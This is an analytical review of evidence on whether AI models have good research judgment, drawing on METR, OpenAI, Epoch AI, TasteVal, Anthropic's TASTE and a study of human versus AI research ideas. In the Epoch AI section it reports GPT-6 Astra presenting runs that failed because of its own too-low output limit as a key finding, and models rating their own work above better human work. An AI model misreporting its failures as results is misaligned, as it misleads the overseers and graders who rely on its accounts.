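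METR has tested models on both gradable and judgment-heavy AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimization tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

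METR also gave models two kinds of work that rely more on judgment: designing new tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers scored the test designs and considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

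The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design. For instance, a competent design could measure something METR already knows. Either way, models have improved at this work but are not yet good at it.

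These results show a gap in ability, but not that judgment is improving more slowly. METR can express progress on checkable tasks as a doubling time, but it can't tell how a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" compares in size with a move from one hour to 27. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Difficulty in grading can therefore hide progress, whether or not it also slows progress down.

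The score for philosophical arguments also depends on people's opinions. One of the five tasks on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. A model that disagrees with the raters loses points even if it is right. The result is good evidence that models don't yet reproduce human judgment of such arguments, but weaker evidence that their judgment is worse.

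An earlier test gives a clearer example of poor judgment. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Most benchmarks specify what the model will be scored on, so it doesn't have to choose the measures of success itself.

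In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had a chance to edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

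### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents do on tasks that its researchers give them. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs trained models for users.

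Ease of grading doesn't explain this difference well. Engineers can test whether serving code returns the right output and how fast it runs. An agent monitoring a training run has to decide whether an odd measurement is a passing fluctuation or the start of a failure, which seems to need more judgment. If models were best at whatever is easiest to test, the results would probably be reversed.

Other differences between the tasks may matter more. Training runs probably behave normally most of the time, so an agent that reports no problem will often be right. Serving code has to work with a large existing system and specialised hardware. Some faults appear only under heavy traffic, and a quick test can miss them, so serving code may be less gradable than it looks. Engineers may also hold it to a higher standard, because one error could affect millions of users.

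The figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned not to delegate tasks that agents usually fail. Two categories are too few to show how much grading matters, but they suggest that it isn't the only important difference between tasks.

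In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that OpenAI's figures undermine forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, he finds that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the beginning of September, the METR-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure, implying that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes.

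Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring clear-cut tasks, a familiar explanation that is probably part of the answer. But his ratios make the gap look larger than success rates would. On these figures, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on tasks of about three hours. That is a drop of 34 percentage points over almost four doublings of task length, or about nine points per doubling. Because success falls so slowly with length, moderate differences in reliability produce very large differences in time horizon. An agent that was 20 points more reliable at every length would reach 80% on tasks almost five times as long.

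Naam's METR-based figures are also extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, not measured directly. He discusses the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 90% of the time. Still, a 33-fold gap is much larger than the factor of two or three that Greenblatt estimated, although his estimate was for 50% success.

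If agents really fail one in five 12-minute tasks, weak judgment is probably only one of the reasons. Some requests may leave out information that a colleague would already know, and some failures may come from faulty tools. Training with a better grader could help with some of these problems, but giving the agent more information might help just as much.

### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the work by the standards it applies to employees. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, according to Hong and colleagues. In Hong's November test, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, but no model passed any task.

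A model can have a high average score without completing any task in full. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real failures are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but here too steady progress on individual requirements could look like a sudden jump in complete successes.

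In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who opened the failed runs could have seen the problem quickly, but a grader who read only the write-up might have been impressed by the finding, and training with that grader would then reward the mistake.

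The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could run. This fits the training explanation. But Fable 5.1 also produced a chart that a designer could see at a glance was cluttered, even after it had seen many examples of Epoch's style. Some of the work that models do badly is therefore easy for a person to grade, though hard for a program.

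In the November test, models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They preferred their own work to better work by people, which fits other evidence that AI judges are biased towards their own output. Because there is no test to run on a research plan, an agent often has only its own opinion to go on. If it thinks a mediocre plan is excellent, it has no reason to revise it.

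The finding that models failed every task is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. In November, two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would, though not as well as Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is also a single small organisation, and its staff were grading models that might replace them. Its results are better evidence of which skills models lack than of how much research AI could do.

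### How TasteVal made research taste gradable

Researchers often use "taste" for the ability to pick good problems and good experiments. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a way to grade part of it. The test has eight open-ended AI research problems and works as follows:

1. The problem and the way of scoring solutions are fixed in advance.
2. The model acts as the researcher. It designs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next.
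3. The same coding agent carries out the experiments for every model, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or after 120 hours of ordinary time.

Human experts tackled the same problems, and the best expert attempt at each became the standard for that problem. A model's taste is then a ratio:

experimental taste = computing the expert used to reach a score ÷ computing the model used to reach the same score

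If an expert needs 30 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 13, the model's taste is 2.3 times the expert's. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, achieved that ratio overall, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

The margin of error ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's true advantage could be small. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the eight problems, or about three for each. Opus 5.5 therefore beat the best of only about three attempts at a problem, and an outstanding specialist might still do better.

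The reported speed of progress depends heavily on the measure. Models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved, compared with every 14 months before that. When measured by final score, it has kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because extra computing often has diminishing returns, so a small improvement in the score can look like a large improvement in taste. For example, if doubling the computing adds only two points to the score, a model that scores 2.4 points higher than an expert with the same computing will match the score of an expert with 2.3 times as much.

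TasteVal is still the best evidence against the idea that AI must be slow to learn research judgment. Designing experiments and learning from them takes judgment, and a model did it more efficiently than experienced people. Grading this skill didn't require anyone to judge whether an experiment was a good idea, because good choices lead to better scores later. The same approach could work wherever someone can set a fixed goal, carry out the decisions quickly and measure the result.

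However, TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick interesting problems, which is part of Sherburn's definition of research taste. TasteVal also tells the model what counts as success. In METR's open-ended test, Mythos 5 had to decide that for itself and chose badly. A model could do very well on TasteVal and still spend months on an unimportant question.

Even when taste can be graded, it is expensive to train. If a developer gave the full 40 chip-hours to each of the 5.3 million attempts in a run like DeepSeek's, the experiments would take 212 million chip-hours, or $424 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If each of the roughly 650 rounds took the full 120 hours, the run would last almost nine years. Developers would use fewer attempts and smaller experiments, but what works in small experiments may not work in large ones.

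### Rating research ideas before anyone tries them

Asking experts which proposals look best is a quicker way to grade the choice of research projects. Anthropic did this for TASTE, a separate benchmark with a similar name. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers chose between them. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with its verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time.

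A coin toss would agree half the time, so Fable 5 beat chance by about a third as much as a person did. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be little better than chance at predicting these preferences. It is probably worse than a typical researcher. Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree, so researchers would probably agree less about an ordinary set of proposals.

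TasteVal and TASTE measure different things, so this result need not contradict TasteVal's. TasteVal scores a model on whether its experiments work, while TASTE scores it on whether it shares researchers' opinions about experiments nobody has run yet. Those opinions are useful for grading only if they predict which projects will turn out well.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts in language processing had rated research ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from people, without knowing which were which. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, written by either a person or an AI model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source.

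The AI's ideas lost significantly more of their original score than the human ideas did on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This erased the AI's lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures. Experts who had seen only the proposals had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones.

The early ratings were wrong in a consistent direction, so collecting more of them would not help, and a model trained on them could learn to write ideas that sound novel but then disappoint. The comparisons in TASTE avoid one version of this problem. An AI wrote all the proposals, so a general preference for AI's ideas can't favor one over another. But the experts may still prefer proposals that sound best over those that would work best.

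The study is small, and the ideas came from a model that is now about two years old. Current models may be better at anticipating which ideas will work. The second set of ratings also came from reviewers, who often disagree about papers, so those ratings are an imperfect measure of which ideas were good. But those reviewers could see experimental results that the first group could only guess at.

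The 43 projects took more than 4,300 hours, or over two years' work for one person, and produced 43 final grades, which is far too slow for training. AI agents could now carry out many such projects at much lower cost, and developers could use the results to correct the experts' early ratings. This would work best for ideas that a few days of computing can test. It would help much less with a proposal for a new field of research, which might take a decade to show its value.
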